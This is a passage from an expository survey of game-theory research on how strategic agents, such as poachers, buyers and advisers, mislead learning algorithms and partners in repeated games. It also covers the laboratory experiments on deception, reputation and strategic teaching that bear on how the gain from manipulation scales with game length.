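A learner can exploit the manipulator's impatience. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a learner that ignores each observation until D rounds later. Nothing the manipulator does now can affect the learner's play before then. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the rounds after the delay can add at most

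γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

to the manipulator's payoff, as valued now. A rational manipulator will therefore never give up more than this in any one round to mislead the learner.

| Manipulator's γ | Limit with a delay of 50 rounds | Delay needed for a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | about 50 rounds |
| 0.99 | 60 | about 760 rounds |

A limit of 60 gives no protection, because no single round is worth more than 1. Making the effective horizon ten times as long increases the required delay about 15-fold.

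In the first example of a ranger and a poacher, the poacher's payoffs ran from −5 to 8, a range of 13, so his limit is 13 times what it would be with a range of 1. With a γ of 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, he would give up at most 0.67. Raiding the south instead of the north would lose him 1, which is more than his limit, so he would raid the north.

A low limit doesn't make the manipulator completely honest. If two sites are worth almost the same to the poacher, he can raid the slightly worse one at almost no loss. The learner therefore has to allow for small lies. In Haghtalab and colleagues' method for security games, the defender infers from each attack that the target needs at least as much coverage as it had, minus a small safety margin.

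The defender's regret is its total shortfall from what its best patrol would earn against an honest attacker. With n targets, this regret grows no faster than n(log T + T_γ), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The patrol approaches the equilibrium patrol, so if γ stays fixed as the game gets longer, the attacker's per-round gain over equilibrium shrinks to zero. The result no longer guarantees this if the attacker's effective horizon, T_γ, grows in proportion to the game's length, T.

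### What does waiting cost the learner?

The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, so that each copy acts only once every D rounds. Each copy makes the same early mistakes, so the total regret can be up to D times as high. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this regret by having the defender try one new patrol and then use the best patrol found so far until the delay is over. These waiting rounds add little regret once the defender has found a good patrol.

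Classifying people who can alter their own data is a harder game for the learner. Haghtalab and colleagues' limit on the learner's total regret is proportional to T_γ^(1/4) × T^(3/4), so the game has to be 10,000 times as long for the limit per round to fall to a tenth.

The defender also needs to know γ to choose the delay. If it doesn't know γ, it can run several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. An attacker may fool the fast searches, but the slow ones are reliable, so the defender looks for a patrol consistent with as many of the slower searches as possible. This makes the part of the regret that depends on T_γ larger by a factor of roughly log T. Whether a learner can avoid this increase is an open question.

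Delay also works when the learner sees much less. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a manipulator that has a new private type in every round and may lie about it. The learner sees neither the manipulator's actions nor its payoffs, and doesn't know γ. With a delay, the learner's total regret still grows only about as fast as √T.

None of this helps in a very short game. A ranger who has only eight rounds can't wait 50 before using what she sees.

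### Buyers who refuse good prices

Sellers face the same problem when they learn what to charge. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) models a seller who names a price in each round and a buyer, the same one every time, who accepts or refuses it. An honest buyer accepts any price below the item's value to him, while a strategic buyer refuses some of these prices so that the seller will charge less later. Online advertising, where an auction often has only one bidder, inspired the model.

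Ordinary no-regret learning doesn't protect the seller. If the buyer refuses every price above 0.01, 0.01 is the best fixed price in hindsight, and a seller who charges it has no regret while earning almost nothing. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

In their simplest method, the seller starts with a price of 1 and lowers it by a fixed percentage after every refusal, but never raises it. The buyer should keep refusing while the next price cut is worth more to him than the item he misses. If the item is worth v to him and each refusal multiplies the price by β, a buyer who discounts will start accepting in a long game when the price reaches

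v(1 − γ)/(1 − γβ).

The seller lowers the price by about 1% at a time in a game of 10,000 rounds and by about 0.1% in a game of a million rounds. The table shows the price at which a buyer who values the item at 0.5 starts to accept. An honest buyer would start to accept at about 0.5.

| Buyer's γ | Effective horizon | Price accepted, T = 10,000 | Price accepted, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
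| 0.9 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 (no discounting) | T | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

For every buyer in the table who discounts, the gain per round is smaller in the longer game, because the seller can lower the price more slowly. For the buyer who doesn't discount, the gain rises slightly, from about 0.47 to 0.50. Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's total loss is at most proportional to T_γ√T, so when γ is fixed, the loss per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

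### Why can't a seller learn from a perfectly patient buyer?

Amin and colleagues also prove that, with any pricing algorithm, the seller loses at least T_γ/12 in total against some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount, the loss averages at least 1/12 per round, however long the game lasts.

An example with two possible buyers shows why. The item is worth 0.5 to one and 1 to the other, and neither discounts future rounds. Let q be the share of rounds in which the low-value buyer gets the item. He won't pay more than 0.5 for it on average, so the seller earns at most 0.5q per round from him. That is at least 0.5(1 − q) less than the seller would earn by selling to him at 0.5 every round.

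The high-value buyer can copy every decision of the low-value buyer, who gets the item in a fraction q of the rounds. The high-value buyer would then gain at least 0.5 each time he got the item, or at least 0.5q per round on average. The seller's prices must leave him at least that well off, so the seller loses at least 0.5q per round against him. This loss and the loss against the low-value buyer add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

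If the buyer doesn't discount future rounds, repetition doesn't help the seller, because a high-value buyer can copy a low-value one for a thousand rounds as easily as for one. Amin and colleagues' general proof likewise reduces the repeated game to a single sale. If the buyer does discount, however, the seller can learn his value in the early rounds and charge him nearly all of it later, because the later rounds matter little to him when he decides whether to lie.

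The lower bound includes losses that don't come from deception. A seller who always charged 0.5 would give nobody a reason to lie, but would still lose 0.5 per round against the high-value buyer. The patient buyer's gain stays steady because his value is private and the seller can't profit from discovering it.

### Making a false answer cost more

Haghtalab and colleagues also applied their delay to pricing. Their seller tests a price in the middle of the range where the buyer's value might lie, then charges a low, safe price until the delay is over. The safe price starts at zero, so the seller gives the item away for at least the first 80 rounds or so if γ is 0.9, and for about 1,200 if γ is 0.99. The delay lowers the limit on the seller's total loss to a multiple of log T + T_γ log T_γ.

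*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) lowers the limit to a multiple of T_γ alone. The seller offers a choice between the whole item and a cheaper part of it, such as a lower level of service. If the seller knows that the buyer's value is between 0.375 and 1, the menu is the whole item for 0.57 or 37.5% of it for 0.14. The buyer does better with the whole item if they value it at more than 0.6875, the middle of the range, and with the part if they value it at less.

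The seller offers the same menu for many rounds, and a buyer who switches between the options gets no further offers. To pass for a low-value buyer, a high-value buyer therefore has to take the worse option in each of those rounds. Under Haghtalab and colleagues' method, he would have to lie only once and then wait. The seller also earns something whichever option the buyer picks, but would earn nothing if the buyer refused a price.

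When the buyer's discount factor γ is fixed, Zuo's upper bound on the seller's total loss doesn't grow with the number of rounds T, so the bound on the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T. No menu can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A buyer who doesn't discount can still cost the seller a steady amount per round.

### What if the seller is impatient too?

These methods assume that the seller is perfectly patient. Zuo cites a well-known result that when the seller and buyer discount equally, the seller does best by charging one fixed price throughout. The seller then doesn't use what the buyer's choices reveal, so the buyer has no reason to lie.

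Pricing may be an unusually bad case for the learner, because every buyer wants a lower price and can get one by imitating a buyer with a lower value. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) examines a wider class of games in which both players discount equally, and finds that the learner can learn effectively in most of them, even against a fully informed opponent. One likely reason is that in many games different types want different things, so imitating another type lowers a player's payoff.

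The pricing methods also assume the seller can announce an algorithm and stick to it. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, study a seller who can't commit and instead charges whatever seems best in each round. Some buyers in their model are strategic, and others naively accept any price up to their value.

The effect of naive buyers depends on how long the game lasts. In a two-round game where nearly all buyers are strategic, adding a few naive ones lowers the seller's revenue. A refusal becomes a more believable sign of a low value, since it might come from a naive buyer, so strategic buyers refuse more often.

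Earlier researchers found that an endless game with only strategic buyers has an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away every day, if γ is at least 0.5 and some buyers might value the item at close to nothing. This equilibrium disappears when some buyers are naive, because the seller can earn something from them by charging a positive price. Patel and colleagues find other equilibria in which the seller earns at least a fixed fraction of what it would earn with commitment, even if naive buyers are very rare. But such equilibria can also exist without naive buyers, so theory alone doesn't settle how much strategic buyers gain in a long game.

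### What if the manipulator doesn't know when the game will end?

Many of the most profitable plans against mean-based learners, which favour whichever action has earned the most so far, depend on knowing the number of rounds, T. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the gain remains without that knowledge. In its main example, an employer earns 1 whenever a job succeeds and pays a mean-based worker only for successes.

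| Worker's choice | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed payment earns the employer 1/3 per round. For example, she can pay 1/3 for each success, just enough to get some effort.

In a game of 100 rounds, the employer can do better by offering slightly more than 2/3 for the first 50 rounds and nothing for the last 50. The worker makes full effort in the first half, and she keeps about 1/3 per round. When the payments stop, "some effort" and "full effort" would each have earned him about 8.3 in total. He switches to some effort because it now loses him only 1/6 per round, less than full effort would. At that rate, the total for some effort takes the remaining 50 rounds to fall to zero. The employer earns 1/2 in each of those rounds and pays nothing. Her average over the whole game is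 5/12, a quarter more than the best fixed payment would earn.

If the game continues past round 100, the worker stops making any effort. The employer can limit her losses by paying 1/3 for each success from then on. The table shows her gain per round over the best fixed payment.

| Game ends after round | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing after round 50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.29 |
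| Pays 1/3 again from round 101 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If she resumes payment, she keeps the gain she has already made, but it is a one-off gain of about 8.3, so it adds less per round in a longer game. She makes it by letting the average payment fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and to repeat it she would first have to overpay for a long time to raise the average again.

Guruganesh and colleagues turn this into a general limit. To stay a given percentage ahead at every possible end date, the employer has to use up the same amount of the worker's accumulated goodwill each time the game doubles in length, and that goodwill is finite. In this example, she can't guarantee an advantage of ε over the best fixed payment if the latest possible end date is more than e^(1/(2ε)) times the earliest.

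| Latest end date ÷ earliest | 1 (known) | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage if she plans for the earliest date, then pays 1/3 | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| No plan can guarantee more than | 25% | 25% | 22% | 11% | 7% |

The best guarantee lies between the two rows. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if there is an advantage when T is known, some of it always remains when T is unknown, but that choosing among plans at random can't beat the upper limit. For some probability distributions over end dates, even knowing the probabilities doesn't help. The worker, by contrast, can use a no-regret algorithm without knowing T.

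### Would a hidden end date have changed the security-game result?

Nguyen and Sinha's attacker knew which step was the last, and so did the poacher in the earlier example, where the ranger believes that the poacher chooses sites at random. The poacher's average gain over equilibrium fell in the longer game because the last step was the only one in which he could collect 5 without pretending.

If he didn't know when the game would end and kept pretending throughout, he would never collect the 5. His average gain would be 0.26 over four steps and 0.31 over eight, so it would rise with the length of the game instead of falling.

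Whether he should keep pretending depends on how long he expects the game to last. Suppose that a single honest step would send the ranger back to the equilibrium patrol for good. He would earn 5 instead of 1.85 in that step, but lose 0.35 in each later one. If the game has the same chance of ending after every step, he should keep pretending only if he expects at least nine more steps after the current one, which means a γ of at least 0.9. If he expected the game to last four or eight steps, he would take the 5 at his first opportunity and never pretend.

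## Do people sacrifice more, or gain more, when the interaction is longer?

In laboratory experiments, people gave up more to hide or mislead when the game was longer. In the one experiment that measured the gain well, the average gain per round was smaller in longer games. Only two of the experiments below varied the number of rounds players knew they would play. The others kept the length fixed and measured what people gave up or what they achieved by it.

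### Hiding a secret for one to five rounds

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information*, had pairs of people play three games of the kind Aumann and Maschler studied. One was the waterhole game, presented as a plain payoff table with a prize of 10 points instead of 1. Each pair played 20 games, four at each length from one round to five, with the same roles throughout. There were 33 pairs, plus 23 control pairs in which neither player knew the secret.

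| Rounds in the game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poacher's predicted payoff per round | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Poacher's actual payoff per round | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Same role in the control pairs | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |
| Gain per round over the control | 2.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Total gain over the control | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
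| Poachers who raided the empty waterhole in round 1 | 3% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 42% |

Knowing the secret was worth roughly the same total in a five-round game as in a one-round game, so the gain per round fell by more than three-quarters. This is close to the theory, which predicts a total of 2.5 for one to three rounds and about 2.9 for four or five. But almost all of the fall came between one round and two, and the gain per round hardly changed from two rounds to five. With this many pairs, a small trend would be hard to detect.

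The last row shows the sacrifice. The ranger had no information in round 1 and guarded each waterhole about equally often, so a poacher who went to the animals earned 5 points on average and one who went to the empty waterhole earned nothing. Poachers therefore gave up an average of about 0.2 points in the first round of a one-round game and 2.1 points in the first round of a five-round game. Over the five rounds, the share of raids on the empty waterhole fell from 42% in round 1 to 29%, 26%, 15% and 2% in the rounds that followed.

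Poachers still hid too little. A poacher who chose by coin toss until the last round and then went to the animals would have averaged 3.0 in a five-round game, whatever the ranger did, but the poachers actually averaged 2.65.

Misleading moves seem to have worked. If a poacher had mostly gone to the empty waterhole in the earlier rounds of a game, he earned 6.0 on average in the next round, compared with 2.2 if he had gone to the animals at least half the time. But the poachers chose when to mislead, so they may have done it against rangers who were easier to fool.

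### A game in which misleading pays every time

In Zamir's game, another of the three, the informed player does best by acting against the secret a quarter of the time. Jacquemet and Koessler rescaled the payoffs so that ignoring the secret earns 3 per round and the best long-run plan earns 4.5.

| Rounds in the game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed player's actual payoff per round | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 |
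| Gain per round over ignoring the secret | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Total gain | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |

Here the total kept growing, and the gain per round levelled off near the predicted 1.5 instead of falling towards zero. In games of three to five rounds, informed players acted against their secret between 11% and 34% of the time before the last round, not far from the ideal 25%. This evidence is weaker than for the waterhole game, because only 11 pairs played and the baseline of 3 was calculated rather than measured in a control group.

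In the third game, players don't benefit from hiding what they know, however long the game lasts. They acted on their information at least 94% of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why players hid information in the other two games.

The journal version of *Using or Hiding Private Information* is more cautious about the fit with theory, reporting that payoffs did not always match the predictions. It still finds that the value of the secret falls as the number of rounds rises.

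### Telling the truth until it matters

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, studied advisers who could win trust and then abuse it. In each round, the adviser learned whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent a message to a listener, who then picked a number between 0 and 1. Human advisers earned more the further the listener's number was from the right answer. One adviser in five was a computer that never lied. After each round, the listener learned whether the message had been true. Round 5 counted five times as much as any other round.

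The obvious way to deceive is to tell the truth in the first four rounds and lie in round 5. Human advisers did this 28% of the time when the game lasted 20 rounds and 5% of the time when it ended after round 5. In the standard equilibrium, the rate is 14% for both lengths, because every hostile adviser has lied by round 5 and the later rounds make no difference.

People pretended far more often in the longer game, but length may not be the whole reason. In the 20-round game, each adviser had to lie 9, 10 or 11 times and tell the truth in the other rounds. Having to tell the truth in some rounds anyway may have encouraged advisers to start with it. The five-round game had no quota. Its listeners were also more suspicious. Before they had caught a lie, they chose numbers 0.38 to 0.44 away from the advice, compared with about 0.29 to 0.33 over the same rounds of the longer game.

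These distances make it possible to estimate the cost of pretending. If a listener chooses a number at distance d from the advice, a lie earns the adviser 100(1 − d)² points in an ordinary round and the truth earns 100d². Telling the truth therefore gives up

100(1 − d)² − 100d² = 100(1 − 2d).

In the 20-round game this comes to between 34 and about 42 points per round, or roughly 150 points over the first four rounds. Even so, advisers who waited until round 5 to lie earned more over the first five rounds (361 points) than those who lied sooner (292 points).

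The 69-point difference is a gain of about 14 points per round over five rounds. After round 5, both groups had been caught lying and listeners largely ignored them. If the two groups earned about the same from then on, the gain over all 20 rounds was only about 3.5 points per round. Ettinger and Jehiel did not find a clear advantage for deceivers in the five-round game, so their results don't show whether the gain per round rises or falls with length.

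Experience also reduced the gain from deception. In sessions where listeners knew what the human advisers were paid for, each player played five 20-round games with changing partners. Deceivers earned 375 points in the first game and 386 in the second, while other advisers earned 298 and 257. In the last three games, the difference was no longer significant. Listeners who had met a deceiver before were much more likely to become cautious in round 5.

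### Paying to teach a partner

In strategic teaching, a player keeps choosing an action that is bad for them now so that their partner comes to expect it and adapts. The partner often ends up with a true belief, so teaching isn't always deception. But like deception, it involves early losses and later gains.

Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, had pairs play 30 rounds of a game with three stable outcomes: one player's favourite, the other player's favourite and a compromise. They found that the more tenacious teachers could reach their favourite outcome at their partner's expense.

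Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) later reanalysed the data in *Convergence*. After 20 rounds, only 18% of pairs had settled on a stable outcome. After 30 rounds, 53% had, each on one player's favourite outcome. Many teachers would therefore have taken losses and gained nothing in return if the game had stopped at round 20. But players who knew they had only 20 rounds might have given up teaching sooner or never started.

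Hyndman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 32 pairs played each of two games for 20 rounds. In every round, players stated what they expected their partner to do and earned money for accurate forecasts. A move can therefore count as a sacrifice if it wasn't the best reply to the player's own forecast. The table shows how often players sacrificed in this way by choosing the equilibrium action, which was the natural thing to teach.

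| Share of all moves | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, rounds 1–10 | 25% | 19% |
| Same partner, rounds 11–20 | 16% | 10% |
| New partner every round, rounds 1–10 | 21% | 13% |

Sacrifices became rarer in the second half, as expected when fewer rounds remain to make up the loss. Another possible reason is that about half the pairs had reached the equilibrium by the end and no longer needed one player to teach the other. Players who changed partners every round made somewhat fewer sacrifices, and in the second game they made no more than random mistakes would produce.

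Success depended heavily on the learner. In 19 of the 27 successful pairs where one player went first, the partner followed within three rounds. In failed attempts, the teacher gave up after 5.6 rounds on average. Learners in successful pairs gave each observation about 0.6 times the weight of the next one, compared with about 0.85 for players in failed pairs. As in the averaging model, a longer memory makes each sacrifice less effective.

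Some players in this experiment had to play 40 extra rounds, but they didn't expect them, so the results can't show how people plan for a longer game. Hyndman and colleagues also didn't measure whether teachers earned more overall than they would have by best responding.

### How long can a teacher afford to wait?

In *Learning and Sophistication*, Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) varied how much one player in each pair could lose and gain by teaching. Each of their four games had a good stable outcome and a bad one. A player who tries to lead the partner out of the bad outcome loses a little in every round until the partner follows, and gains in every round afterwards. The last column comes from the reanalysis by Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues.

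| Loss per round while teaching | Gain per round after success | Longest attempt that can break even in 20 rounds | Pairs that settled on the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 17 rounds | 53% |
| 12 | 28 | 14 rounds | 38% |
| 4 | 8 | 13 rounds | 42% |
| 12 | 8 | 8 rounds | 27% |

Pairs did best where teaching required little sacrifice and brought a large gain, and worst where the reverse was true. The third column is calculated from the payoffs and grows in proportion to the length of the game, so in a 40-round game a teacher could keep trying for about twice as long and still come out ahead. People respond to the sacrifice and the gain as this calculation suggests, so they would probably also be more patient in a longer game. All four games lasted 20 rounds, however, so they don't test this.

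### When do people stop pretending?

Most people seem to understand that pretending is pointless in the last round. In the waterhole games of two or more rounds, poachers went straight to the animals at least 95% of the time in the final round.

An experiment by Fehr, Kübler and Danz, which Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues also reanalysed, shows the same thing after a much longer pretence. The 27 pairs each played 20 rounds. In six pairs, one player kept choosing an action that wasn't a best reply, because it held the partner to an outcome better for both than the equilibrium. All six players stopped doing this in the last round and took the extra payoff, a one-off gain like the one an attacker can take in the last step of a security game.

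People's timing matches theory less closely when theory predicts that they will give up the pretence gradually. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, hostile advisers told the truth until round 5 twice as often as the equilibrium predicts. Waiting benefited them because listeners trusted them too much when the stakes were highest.

Lending games fit the theory better. In Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), a borrower faces a series of eight lenders, each of whom can see whether the borrower repaid earlier loans. Borrowers who stood to gain from defaulting usually repaid at first and defaulted more often as the last loan approached. Ettinger and Jehiel note that the standard equilibrium describes earlier reputation experiments fairly well. In those games, unlike theirs, a player can benefit repeatedly from a good reputation, as the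 chain store does. The timing of defaults doesn't show how the gain per round would change with more lenders.

### Playing against learning algorithms

In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) had people play against computers in a large internet experiment. The game was a duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. Each computer followed one of five learning rules, and the players didn't know which. People often tried to steer the computer, and they exploited every rule except imitation.

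As an invented example of steering, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. In equilibrium the person and the computer each produce 4 and earn 16. If the person switches to 6, the price falls to 2 and the person earns only 12 in that round. A computer that best responds to the previous round then cuts its output to 3, and the person earns 18 from then on. Over T rounds, the total gain from always producing 6 instead of 4 is 2(T − 1) − 4, so the gain per round is 0.5 over four rounds, 1.25 over eight and close to 2 in a very long game.

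A computer that imitates would behave differently, copying whichever output earned more. If the person produces 6 and the computer produces 4, the person earns 12 and the computer 8, so the computer switches to 6. With both producing 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If the person instead cuts output to 3, the computer earns more than the person and keeps producing 4. The person then earns 15, less than in equilibrium.

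Duersch and colleagues compared learning rules and found that people can exploit most of them. This is good evidence that ordinary players can find profitable plans without solving for the best one. But the study didn't compare game lengths, so it doesn't show that players would earn more per round in a longer game.

### Hiding ability at work

The ratchet effect is a similar problem between workers and employers, or between firms and government planners. A worker who produces a lot this month may face a higher target next month, so able workers produce less than they could.

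In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu tested whether firms hide how productive they are, with Chinese students and managers as subjects. At first, productive firms often revealed how productive they were and received tougher targets. With experience, more of them learned to produce as little as the less productive firms. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when either workers or firms had to compete. Neither experiment tested how the gain from hiding ability depends on the length of the relationship.

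A simple calculation suggests that the gain per month from deception could rise with the length of the interaction. Suppose a worker loses 1 each month they hold back and would lose 3 each month under a raised target, and that the employer permanently raises the target after one month of high output. The worker's best deception is to hold back until the last month. Compared with working at full capacity from the start, this gains 2 in every month except one, which averages 1 per month over two months and 1.8 per month over ten. If the employer never becomes suspicious, a two-month experiment would therefore show only about half of what the same worker could gain per month in a long job.
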